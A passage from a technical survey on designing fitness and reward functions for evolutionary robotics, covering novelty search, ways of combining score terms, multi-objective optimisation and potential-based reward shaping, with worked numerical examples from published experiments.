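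They also mapped a maze and found that ten-step empowerment was generally highest in the cells with the shortest average path to everywhere else. They calculated these values for fixed positions and did not evolve a controller. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), they used the measure as a fitness function, but to evolve sensors and actuators. They noted that a creature in darkness would keep its eyes if it could produce a flash and see it, even if the flash had no use. They had not tested their hypothesis that empowerment might lead to behaviours such as light-seeking.

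### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards a controller for behaving differently from its predecessors. The designer describes each robot's behaviour by a list of numbers, such as its final position. The program keeps an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they appeared, and scores a new behaviour $x$ by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

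$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. Take the lamp behind a wall, with $k = 2$. A robot that stops at the wall, 5 and 10 centimetres from where two others stopped, scores 7.5. One that heads round the wall and finishes 90 and 110 centimetres from its nearest neighbours scores 100. Selection now keeps the robot that the closeness score would have discarded.

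*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared novelty search with ordinary fitness on mazes and on a simulated two-legged robot. Fitness was closeness to the goal in the mazes and the squared distance travelled for the robot. All methods used NEAT with the same settings, and a third set of maze runs used random selection.

| Test | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
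| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Two-legged robot, mean distance in 15 seconds | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while fitness-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than chance. With the walker, useful behaviour can appear without a reward for it because once the search has found several ways to fall over, a robot has to stay up longer to do something new. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

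These differences are large, but the fitness functions were plain. Lehman and Stanley built the mazes to be deceptive and left out the aids that most designers give walking robots, such as enforced symmetry. The experiments show that novelty search beat an unshaped score, which is a weaker result than beating a carefully shaped one.

The maze without two outer walls shows a limit of rewarding novelty. A complete outer wall keeps new end points inside the maze, where they are relevant to solving it. With two walls missing, a robot can escape and reach endless new end points by wandering off in slightly different directions, none of which helps it learn to get through the maze.

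### What the designer still chooses

Each of these formulas needs a description of the robot's experience, which the designer supplies. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the diversity that novelty search finds depends on the beliefs of the person who defines "behaviour". *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists the time horizon and sensor resolution among the factors that determine the value of empowerment. With several agents, the designer must also choose whose empowerment to maximise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) considers agents that maximise their own and agents that maximise a chosen neighbour's.

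Entropy depends on how finely the algorithm divides the readings into states. If the states are so narrow that no two readings share one, every 2,000-step episode scores $\log_2 2000$, about 11 bits. If one state covers all the readings, every episode scores 0. Delarboulas and colleagues set the radius of a state to 0.2 for entropy and 0.4 for discovery, and did not report how other values would change the results.

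The swarm experiments by Gomes and colleagues show how much such a choice can matter. Five simulated robots had to share a charging station that held one at a time. The fitness function gave 90% of its weight to the number of survivors and 10% to their average energy. Evolution reached nearly perfect scores in 10 of 30 runs but never produced a viable controller in another 10. In some failures the robots stood still to save energy, and in others one robot occupied the charger while the rest ran down.

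Novelty search succeeded consistently when behaviour was described by the number of surviving robots and their average energy, and its best solutions had four or five survivors. When the researchers added the robots' average speed and distance from the charger to the description, scores fell significantly. Most of the behaviours the search explored then left one survivor or none, because it is easier to find a new speed than a new way to keep robots alive.

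The successful description thus contained nearly the same two quantities as the fitness function. Novelty search dropped the assumption that more survivors are better, but the designer had still decided that survivors matter. The shorter description also ignored speed, so the search less often found one of the most promising strategies, in which robots wait almost motionless near the charger to save energy.

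In a separate task, seven robots had to gather into one group, and how they did so depended on what the description recorded. When it recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group, robots in many swarms used the arena's walls to find each other, whereas they tended to follow one another in files when it recorded the number of clusters. Novelty search matched the fitness function's scores when the description combined both measures.

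Gomes and colleagues argue in defense of novelty search that a designer needs to know which features are relevant, but not how they affect success or in what order they should evolve. A shaping term requires that extra knowledge. The maze task supports their argument, since a robot's final position contains no information about the goal or the route. Lehman and Stanley also found that the description of behavior need not be precise. When they replaced exact positions with the squares of a grid, the search solved the hard maze even with 16 squares, though it took about three times as long. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one did not significantly harm the search.

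Novelty search did worse when the behaviour description grouped unrelated places together. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This description treated a robot in a dead end the same as one on the correct route at an equal distance from the goal. A behaviour description usually contains less of the solution than a task term does, as the defenders argue, but a poor choice can still remove the intermediate steps that the search needs.

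Researchers have tried to take the choice of behaviour description away from the designer. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) proposed a systematic way to derive descriptions for groups of robots, but still added a task score because large or irrelevant descriptions mislead novelty search. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) learned the description instead. So did *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), which used novelty as the whole fitness function for a swarm, then grouped the results and returned representative behaviours to the user, so the designer's judgement comes at the end of the search. Hand-made descriptions are still in use, however. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) ran novelty search on several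 mazes at once and described each robot by its final position.

### When to add the task back

A general principle produces useful behaviour when the environment leaves few other ways to score. Enclosing walls limited the options for novelty search, and gravity limited them for the walker. Maximising entropy requires surroundings that look different from place to place. In an empty arena a robot has one state whatever it does, and with a single touch sensor it has two, so evolution faces a bootstrap problem again. Rich sensors such as cameras cause the opposite problem, because distances between long lists of numbers are a poor measure of which scenes are alike.

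The right principle can also change with the environment. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes two small grid worlds for reinforcement learners. In one, the agent must catch butterflies that move at random. A reward for avoiding surprise suits this task, while a reward for prediction errors makes the agent chase the random motion for its own sake. The other is a static maze, where an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can stand still. A designer who chooses between these rewards based on what the world contains is using knowledge of the task.

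The usual remedy for aimless variety is to combine the principle with a task score. Gomes and colleagues tried two ways on the charging task. One was a weighted sum, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each generation:

$$\text{score} = 0.25 \times \text{fitness} + 0.75 \times \text{novelty}.$$

The other used fitness only as a minimum requirement. Controllers with fitness below a threshold scored zero, and the rest competed on novelty. Each generation, the threshold rose a quarter of the way towards the population's median fitness, and it never fell. For example, with a threshold of 0.20 and a median of 0.40, the next threshold would be 0.25.

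Both methods scored significantly higher than pure novelty search with the four-feature description that had misled it, and they still found the same broad range of behaviours. With the two-feature description, they did about as well as novelty alone. The task score was most useful where the description was poor. Lehman and Stanley suggest another way to combine the two, using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an ordinary fitness function to refine it.

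Although the argument for rewarding novelty is general, both combinations that Gomes and colleagues tested reintroduced parameters whose values were not derived but chosen through trials on one task. They tried 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for the weight on novelty and chose 0.75. They tried the same three values for the percentile that set the threshold and chose 0.50.

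## Combining several terms into one score

Gomes and colleagues needed a weight because they added a novelty score to a task score. Most hand-made fitness functions also have several terms that must be combined into a single number for selection. A designer can add the terms, multiply them or take only the smallest, and can first transform each one with a root or another nonlinear function. Each of these choices can change which controller scores highest.

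### The Khepera formula

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved controllers that drove a real robot around a looping corridor without hitting the walls. The robot was a Khepera, which is 5.5 centimetres across and has two wheels and eight infrared sensors. At each step it earned

$$\Phi = V\left(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\right)(1-i),$$

where all three quantities run from 0 to 1:

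- $V$ is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. A robot that stands still has $V = 0$.
- $\Delta v$ is the difference between the wheels' speeds, counting backwards as negative. It is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. Without this term, a robot could earn full marks for speed by spinning on the spot.
- $i$ is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which rises as the robot gets closer to a wall.

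The robot could measure all three with its own wheels and sensors, so evolution ran without an overhead camera.

Multiplying the terms has a different effect from averaging them. The table compares a robot that stands still in open space with one that drives along a gentle curve near a wall ($V = 0.5$, $\Delta v = 0.25$, $i = 0.3$).

| Robot | $V$ | $1-\sqrt{\Delta v}$ | $1-i$ | Average | Product |
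|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Moving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.175 |

Averaging the terms rewards a motionless robot for never turning and never approaching a wall, while multiplying them gives it a score of zero. A designer can predict this before any trial, so multiplying is a principled choice when a controller must satisfy every term to be useful.

A product also needs no weights. If a designer doubles one term, every robot's product doubles and their order stays the same, whereas doubling a term in a sum gives it twice the influence. But partial success earns little under a product. If every robot in the first generation has a zero in one of its terms, the whole population scores zero and the bootstrap problem returns. The Khepera avoided this because random networks usually turn the wheels at least a little. Most of the first robots spun on the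 spot, but the best moved straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, which was enough for selection to begin.

The score also depends on whether the terms are multiplied before or after they are averaged over the episode. Suppose a robot spends half its time driving fast against a wall ($V = 1$, $i = 1$) and the other half standing still in the open ($V = 0$, $i = 0$). The product of speed and clearance is zero at every step, so its average is also zero. If the designer averaged each term first and then multiplied, the same robot would score $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, although it was never both moving and clear of the wall.

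The square root makes the score penalize small deviations from a straight line much more heavily. At $\Delta v = 0.04$, the root is 0.2, so the robot loses 20% of its score instead of 4%. The root makes the penalty ten times as large at $\Delta v = 0.01$ and twice as large at 0.25, but doesn't change it at 1. Floreano and Mondada explained what each term rewards but gave no reason for the root. Floreano's later tutorial slides, *Evolutionary robotics*, drop the straightness term for a more complex environment, leaving $V(1-i)$.

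Evolution took place entirely on the robot. Each of the 80 controllers in a generation drove for 24 seconds, and a generation took about 39 minutes. By around the 50th generation, the best robots drove smooth laps without touching the walls. They also behaved in two ways that the formula does not specify:

- **Speed.** The robots never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, although their wheels could manage 80 and the score rewarded speed. The sensors updated only every 0.3 seconds, so at full speed the robot would have covered 2.4 centimetres between readings. In the narrowest passages, which were 8 centimetres wide, it had only 2.5 centimetres to spare.
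- **Direction.** The formula pays equally for driving forwards and backwards, and the robot's body is round. In every run, however, the robots came to drive with the same side in front, the one with six of the eight sensors. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population.

### Sums, products and minima across environments

A designer also has to combine scores when a controller must work in several environments. *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) compares three ways of doing this, in work first published in 2018. Simulated robots had to reach a light 9 units away, on a different side in each environment. The score for each environment was the robot's final light sensor reading, $1/d^2$ at a distance $d$ from the light. The overall score was the sum, the product or the minimum of these readings.

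Powers tested each method on three robots, one with legs, one with wheels and one with both, and ran evolution 30 times for each pairing of method and robot. The table shows how far from the light the best controller ended in its worse environment, averaged over the 30 runs.

| Score | Legs | Wheels | Legs and wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.18 | 8.39 | 5.92 |
| Product | 6.53 | 3.59 | 1.23 |
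| Minimum | 5.83 | 3.58 | 1.30 |

With the sum, the legged and wheeled robots typically finished barely closer to one of the lights than they started. The product and the minimum did better, with no significant difference between them. The robot's body also mattered, since even the best score left the legged robot nearly 6 units away.

The sum can go wrong when, for example, one controller ends 1 unit from the first light and 9 from the second, while another ends 2 units from both.

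| Score | Distances 1 and 9 | Distances 2 and 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $1/d^2$ | 1.012 | 0.5 | The specialist |
| Product of $1/d^2$ | 0.012 | 0.063 | The generalist |
| Minimum of $1/d^2$ | 0.012 | 0.25 | The generalist |
| Sum of distances (lower is better) | 10 | 4 | The generalist |

The last row, which Powers did not test, shows that adding is only part of the problem. The sensor reading rises so steeply near a light that one close approach outweighs complete failure elsewhere. A sum of plain distances would have ranked the generalist higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding inverse-square readings, but weaker evidence against sums in general.

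Controllers evolved with the product and the minimum performed similarly, but the mutations that improved them differed. Powers looked at the mutations that had raised the overall score in the ancestry of the best controllers. With the minimum, about half of them brought the robot closer to the light in both environments, compared with 22% to 31% for the other two scores. But these mutations also changed the distances less. For the robot with legs and wheels, the average change was 2.0 units with the minimum and 5.3 with the product.

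Scoring by the minimum requires terms that share a scale, as light readings from two environments do. If a designer took the minimum of a speed in metres per second and a battery level in percent, the speed would nearly always be smaller, so the battery level would hardly affect the score. The minimum also ignores any improvement in a term that isn't the lowest.

When Powers increased the number of environments to four, the product and the minimum still did best with the robot that had both legs and wheels, but no combination solved all four environments.

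### Ranking the final scores

In Powers's experiment, a mutated controller replaced its parent only if it scored higher, so the size of the difference did not matter. Floreano and Mondada instead used roulette-wheel selection, in which a controller's chance of reproducing grows with its score. A controller that scores far above the rest can produce most of the next generation.

Evolution strategies have a similar problem, because a single extreme score can determine the whole step. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that this can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. The usual remedy is the rank-based fitness shaping mentioned earlier, which replaces each score before the step is calculated. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* gives a common version,

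$$u_i = \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N} - 0.5,$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, the worst copy has rank 1 and the best has rank $N$. An alternative is to standardise the scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose five copies score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Ranking gives them −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Standardising gives the first four about −0.5 each and the last about 2, so the search can barely tell the ordinary copies apart.

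Ranking has a principled justification, because any increasing transformation of the final score, such as doubling it, cubing it or taking its logarithm, leaves the order unchanged and so has no effect on the search. A designer who uses ranks does not have to decide whether a score of 100 is 25 times as good as a score of 4. The values given to each rank have weaker support. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* calls the choice arbitrary and uses a version that gives zero to the worse half of the population. *Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that the choice made little difference in practice as long as the values depended only on ranks.

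This guarantee applies only to the final score. If a designer applies a nonlinear function to the scores before averaging them, the order can change. Suppose controller A scores 1 and 9 in two episodes, and controller B scores 4.5 in both.

| | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5 | 4.5 | A |
| Mean of the square roots | 2 | 2.12 | B |

The root reduces the benefit of A's one excellent episode, so it favours the more consistent controller. Squaring the scores would have the opposite effect. A designer can justify either choice in advance by deciding whether the task needs reliability or an occasional outstanding result.

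The same limit applies to the terms inside a score. For a single time step, ranking by the Khepera product is the same as ranking by

$$\log V + \log\left(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\right) + \log(1-i).$$

Multiplying positive terms ranks controllers in the same order as adding the terms' logarithms. A logarithm falls without limit as its term approaches zero, so one very poor term can outweigh the others. Ranking controllers by their total score cannot correct a sum in which one term is a hundred times larger than another, because the larger term has already determined the order.

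### Robots that walked but did not gather

Pagliuca and Vitanza, in *Enhancing Aggregation in Locomotor Multi-Agent Systems*, ran into this problem in 2024 with an evolution strategy that ranked its scores. They simulated five identical four-legged robots, which had to walk towards a target while staying together. At each step, the group earned the average over its members of

$$P_i + D_i + S_i + J_i,$$

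where $P$ rewarded walking, and $S$ and $J$ were small penalties for straining the motors and joints. The gathering term was

$$D_i = e^{-100\,\hat d_i},$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the average amount by which robot $i$'s distances from the other four differ from 1.5 metres.

The robots learned to walk in all 30 runs but never gathered. Most kept their starting cross formation, and the gathering term contributed almost nothing to their scores. Pagliuca and Vitanza gave three reasons. Walking was easier because it did not depend on the other robots, moving towards a neighbour could mean giving up progress towards the target, and the terms may have differed in scale.

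Under this formula, the difference in scale was severe. A robot whose distances are wrong by 1 centimetre on average earns 0.37. At 10 centimetres it earns 0.00005, and at a metre the reward is too small to influence the search. Nearly every arrangement of the robots therefore scores effectively zero for gathering, so selection has no differences in score to act on.

The group as a whole also could not meet the target. On flat ground, no more than three robots can all be 1.5 metres from one another. One robot can be that distance from the other four by standing in the middle, but those four cannot then all be 1.5 metres from each other. The group's average for $D$ can therefore hardly exceed 0.2 per step, while the total score averaged about 1.8 per step and came mostly from walking.

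The printed formula could have led a designer to expect the opposite imbalance, because it defines $P$ as the distance covered since the previous step. The plotted tracks are up to about 40 metres long over 1,000 steps, so $P$ would average at most about 0.04 per step, less than the maximum reward for gathering. The reported scores are far too high for that, so the program probably measured walking as a speed in metres per second. Comparing the terms' actual values on a few random and hand-made controllers before the 30 runs would have exposed the problem.

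The score was one obstacle, and the controllers' inputs were another. The inputs covered the robot's own body and the direction of the target, but not where the other robots were, so even a well-balanced score could not have taught a robot to approach its neighbours.

In 2025, Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza, in *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to repair the experiment. They replaced the gathering term with a Gaussian curve,

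$$D_i = 7\,e^{-\hat d_i^{\,2}/8^2},$$

which they chose empirically from seven candidates because it sloped more gently. The table compares it with the old term, taking $\hat d$ in metres.

| Average error in distance | Old term | New term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 m | 0.00005 | 7.00 |
| 1 m | practically 0 | 6.89 |
| 5 m | practically 0 | 4.74 |
| 10 m | practically 0 | 1.47 |

The new curve still rewards robots for approaching each other when they are several metres apart. A designer could have justified this property in advance, but the height of 7 and the width of 8 have no such justification. The curve also levels off near its maximum. A group with an average error of 1 metre already earns 98% of the reward, so it gains little by reducing its error further.

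At the same time, the researchers split evolution into two phases. They rewarded only walking in the first, then cut the walking reward to a tenth and added the gathering term in the second. They also gave each robot a camera that could detect the others up to 8 metres away.

They first tested the curve on an easier task, in which five wheeled robots only had to gather in a walled arena 5 metres square. The evidence that this worked is the robots' final positions, in a compact group near the centre, rather than the reported average score of 1.19. That score doesn't follow from the printed formula if distances are in metres, since even an average error of 7.07 metres, the full diagonal of the arena, would score 3.2. The paper also gives a target distance of 1.5 millimetres for robots 17 centimetres across, which is impossible if it is measured between the robots' centres. The units need checking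 before anyone uses the formula or compares its values.

The walking robots improved only slightly. In some runs most of the group moved closer together, in others it scattered, and in most it ended in something like the original cross. On average, the robots became more spread out during an episode. Their dispersion, measured from squared distances to the group's centre, ended at 223, although it was 86 and 97 in two of the best cases. The 2024 paper did not report this measure, so the two versions cannot be compared numerically. Because the curve, the phases and the camera all changed together, it is unclear which of them helped.

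### Keeping the objectives separate

A designer can use multi-objective optimisation instead of combining the terms, and let evolution search for a range of compromises. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front, and the designer chooses from these after the run.

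Suppose four controllers have these scores for speed and for clearance from walls:

| Controller | Speed | Clearance | Equal-weight average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

C dominates D, so the front consists of A, B and C. No weighted average can select C, because giving more weight to speed favours A and giving more to clearance favours B. The product selects C but discards A and B, which the designer might have wanted to see.

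Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared the two approaches in three simulated experiments. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and changed only how it evaluated and selected controllers. The multi-objective version did this using the size of the region that the controllers dominate. In the example, removing D would not change this region. With D gone, removing C would shrink it by 0.12, while removing A or B would shrink it by only 0.045.

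The first experiment, navigating a maze, was based on the Khepera study. Its single score multiplied speed, straightness and clearance at each step, but left out the square root used in the Khepera score. The multi-objective version treated fast, straight driving as one objective and clearance as the other. The researchers also tried weighted sums of these two objectives, with five sets of weights.

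The single product was better at finding controllers that scored highly on both objectives. But those controllers explored badly, each covering less than 20% of the maze. They drove fast and escaped from walls by spinning quickly, always in the same direction, which left them trapped in part of the circuit. The multi-objective runs also produced robots that followed a wall at a lower speed and explored the maze well. The weighted sums found such robots only occasionally. With a weight of 0.2 on driving, the search settled on controllers that avoided walls without travelling, and with 0.6 or more it settled on controllers that drove fast without avoiding walls.

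Neither objective measured how much of the maze a robot covered, so the designer still had to judge after the multi-objective search that wall-following was the better behaviour. The experiment also does not show that the 1994 formula was poor, since the real Kheperas had completed full laps under it. Trianni and López-Ibáñez left out the root and also used a different robot, maze and neural network.

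**Flocking.** Ten robots had to travel as a group. One objective measured how far the group's centre travelled, and the other measured how close the robots were to it at the end. As in the later experiments by Ramos and colleagues, neither objective rewarded alignment directly.

Equal weights on movement and cohesion, the natural choice for a designer with no other information, did poorly. The search tended to settle on tightly packed groups that did not move, and this happened in some runs even with 80% of the weight on movement. A packed group already gets the maximum cohesion score, and its first attempts to move are likely to break it up. With separate objectives, the algorithm could keep both packed groups and moving ones while it searched for robots that stayed together as they moved. Every multi-objective run found groups with reasonably good movement and cohesion.

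Six robots had to switch off 18 beacons scattered around an arena. A beacon switched off only when two robots, or three in a harder version, were within 25 centimetres of it at the same time. The single score was the share of beacons switched off. The multi-objective version added the average share of beacons that each robot visited, whether or not those beacons switched off.

When two robots were enough to switch off a beacon, some single-score runs stayed at zero for many generations before chance produced a first success. Their final controllers were about as good as those from the multi-objective runs. When a beacon needed three robots, most single-score runs never began to improve, while every multi-objective run produced a suitable controller. Robots that visited many beacons were more likely to meet at one, so the multi-objective runs could select for visits before the group had switched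 off any beacon.

A robot that keeps moving to visit more beacons cannot wait for its partners, so the two objectives also conflict. In a weighted sum, the reward for visits would have kept drawing robots away from beacons after they had learned to cooperate. With separate objectives, the designer could choose the controller that switched off the most beacons, regardless of how many visits it made.

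Trianni and López-Ibáñez conclude that a single score is more powerful than separate objectives when the designer already has a good score, which they consider the exception in evolutionary robotics. A single score concentrates the search on one kind of solution, whereas a multi-objective search spreads the same number of trials across the whole Pareto front.

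## Adding helper terms to get the search started

A helper term guides the search before any controller has done the task, but it can also become a goal in its own right. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a reinforcement learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

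*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the fault with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step to the right, that step earns a net 2 points while a step to the left still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it steps right and back. With no time limit, it can collect more than 100 points this way without ever going to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step to the left, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

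### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. The helper term for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. With $\gamma = 1$, the term is the gain in potential, and a step back costs what the step forward earned.

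They proved that a controller is optimal for the task reward plus $F$ exactly when it is optimal for the task reward alone. This holds for any potential, even a poorly chosen one. They also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward, such as a bonus for each step a walker stays upright, may make a suboptimal controller the best one. The designer can therefore know before the first trial that a potential-based term meets Doncieux's strict definition of a process helper.

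The proof rests on a sum that cancels. In an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted total of the helper terms is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) &= \left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \left[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\right] \\
&= \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).
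\end{aligned}$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A controller has no influence over its starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot favour one controller over another. The potential of the final state can, and the theorem's conditions deal with it:

- In a task that never ends, $\gamma$ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded. The factor $\gamma^N$ then shrinks the last term to nothing.
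- With $\gamma = 1$, every controller must eventually reach the same end state, so the last term is the same for all of them.
- If episodes can end in different states, the designer must set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) added the third condition and gave an example of what happens without it. From one state, an agent can move to either of two endings. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero in the starting state, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to choose the ending that earns nothing. The same happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

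When an episode runs out of time, the state at that moment also counts as an end state, wherever the robot is. The condition therefore applies to most experiments in evolutionary robotics, where each controller gets a fixed number of seconds.

Ng and colleagues also suggested choosing a potential by estimating the ideal one, which is the total reward that a perfect controller would still earn from each state. In one of their tests, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step, and each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, with a random move otherwise. They estimated the points the agent would still lose as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 and used the negative of that number as the potential. This choice is principled because they could calculate it from the rules of the grid before any learning.

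### Why the guarantee leaves selection with a tie

Standard evolution selects on episode totals, so the cancelling sum applies. Suppose two robots start 10 metres from a goal and fail to reach it, one ending 8 metres away and the other 2 metres away. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with $\gamma = 1$, and let the task reward be zero unless the robot reaches the goal.

| | Ends 8 m away | Ends 2 m away |
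|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start | −10 | −10 |
| Potential at the end | −8 | −2 |
| Total if the end state keeps its potential | 2 | 8 |
| Total if the end state has a potential of zero | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, each robot earns a point per metre of progress, so selection can prefer the second robot. In the last row, which satisfies the guarantee, the final step adds another 8 points to the first robot's score and another 2 to the second's, which makes their totals equal. A generation in which every robot fails is therefore still tied, as it was before the designer added the term, and the bootstrap problem remains.

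Under the convention in *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the last step adds the starting state's potential instead of zero. The helper terms then add up to 0 for every controller, so the controllers still tie.

The guarantee and the tie have the same cause. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of helper terms that change during training, gives a stronger form of the result, which is that shaping does not change the order of any controllers when the starting state is fixed. An evolutionary algorithm that selects by rank uses only that order, so neither a better potential nor a new potential in each generation would help it.

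Giving each controller its own random starting position can be worse than a tie, because the total of $-\Phi(s_0)$ then differs between controllers. A robot that starts 20 metres away receives 20 points and one that starts 5 metres away receives 5, whatever they do. Using the same set of starting positions for every controller removes this noise.

The other mistake is to take a helper term from a reinforcement learner with, say, $\gamma = 0.99$ and then add up the rewards without discounting, so that the potentials no longer cancel. A robot that stands still 10 metres from the goal earns $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ points at each step, while one standing still 2 metres away earns 0.02. Over a long episode, selection would favour robots that keep away from the goal.

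Keeping the final potential helps selection but changes the objective. The total becomes the task reward plus the closeness score from the lamp example, which is 10 minus the final distance. Suppose arriving earns 5 points. Controller A reaches the goal in half of its trials and falls over at the start in the other half, while controller B always stops 1 metre short.

| | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
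| Task reward alone | 2.5 | 0 | A |
| With the final potential set to zero | 12.5 | 10 | A |
| With the final potential kept | 7.5 | 9 | B |

Raising the reward for arrival above 8 points would put A ahead of B again. But a controller that arrives in only one trial out of ten, and goes nowhere in the other nine, would need a reward above 80 points to beat B. To set the reward, the designer therefore has to guess how rare the first successes will be.

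With selection by rank, the designer can avoid that guess by comparing controllers on the task measure first and using progress only to break ties, so that no amount of progress outweighs an arrival. Like any ranking, this doesn't prevent deception.

### What a step-by-step learner gains

A reinforcement learner can benefit from terms that cancel over the episode because it learns from them before they cancel. The guarantee constrains the policy the learner ends up with, but not how quickly it gets there.

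Some learners keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based rewards or starts with the potential added to its estimates. The helper term therefore works like a better set of initial estimates. Standard evolution keeps no such estimates during an episode, so it can't benefit in this way.

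*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) separates two benefits of helper terms. They can guide a learner towards promising places, and they can spread information about rewards through its estimates more quickly. To isolate the second effect, the researchers had a car drive at random while several learners updated their estimates from the resulting data, so no helper term could influence where the car went.

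The car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal on the right. It has to back up the left slope first to gain momentum. Each step costs 1 point, and an episode ends at the goal or after 2,000 steps. One learner was shaped with a potential that rewarded positions further to the right, which is deceptive because the car must first go left. Another was shaped with a potential that rewarded height. A combined controller chose its actions by a vote between the two learners. The table gives the average number of steps each controller took when tested, over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes.

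| Helper term | First fifth of training | Last fifth of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 785 | 185 |
| Position to the right | 379 | 290 |
| Height | 594 | 182 |
| Vote between the two | 331 | 180 |

The deceptive potential halved the number of steps early in training, but after 100 episodes the learner using it was still far behind the one with no help. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the best controller for each reward, which a learner may need much more than 100 episodes to find. A designer who relies on the theorem still has to test whether a potential saves time.

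### Evolving the potential

Although evolution cannot use safe helper terms on its own controllers, it can search for terms that help another learner. Sapora and colleagues did this with an evolution strategy that adjusts the weights of a neural network, whose output is the potential. In each generation:

1. The program makes 64 perturbed copies of the network.
2. For each copy, it trains a new controller from scratch by reinforcement learning, with the copy's helper term added to the reward.
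3. It records the controller's performance after every update and adds up these values, which gives the area under the learning curve.
4. It moves the weights towards the copies with the larger areas.

The helper terms still cancel in every episode, but selection here acts on potentials. A good potential makes the controller improve sooner, which raises the learning curve. All the candidate potentials have the same optimal controllers, so evolution can select among them for learning speed alone.

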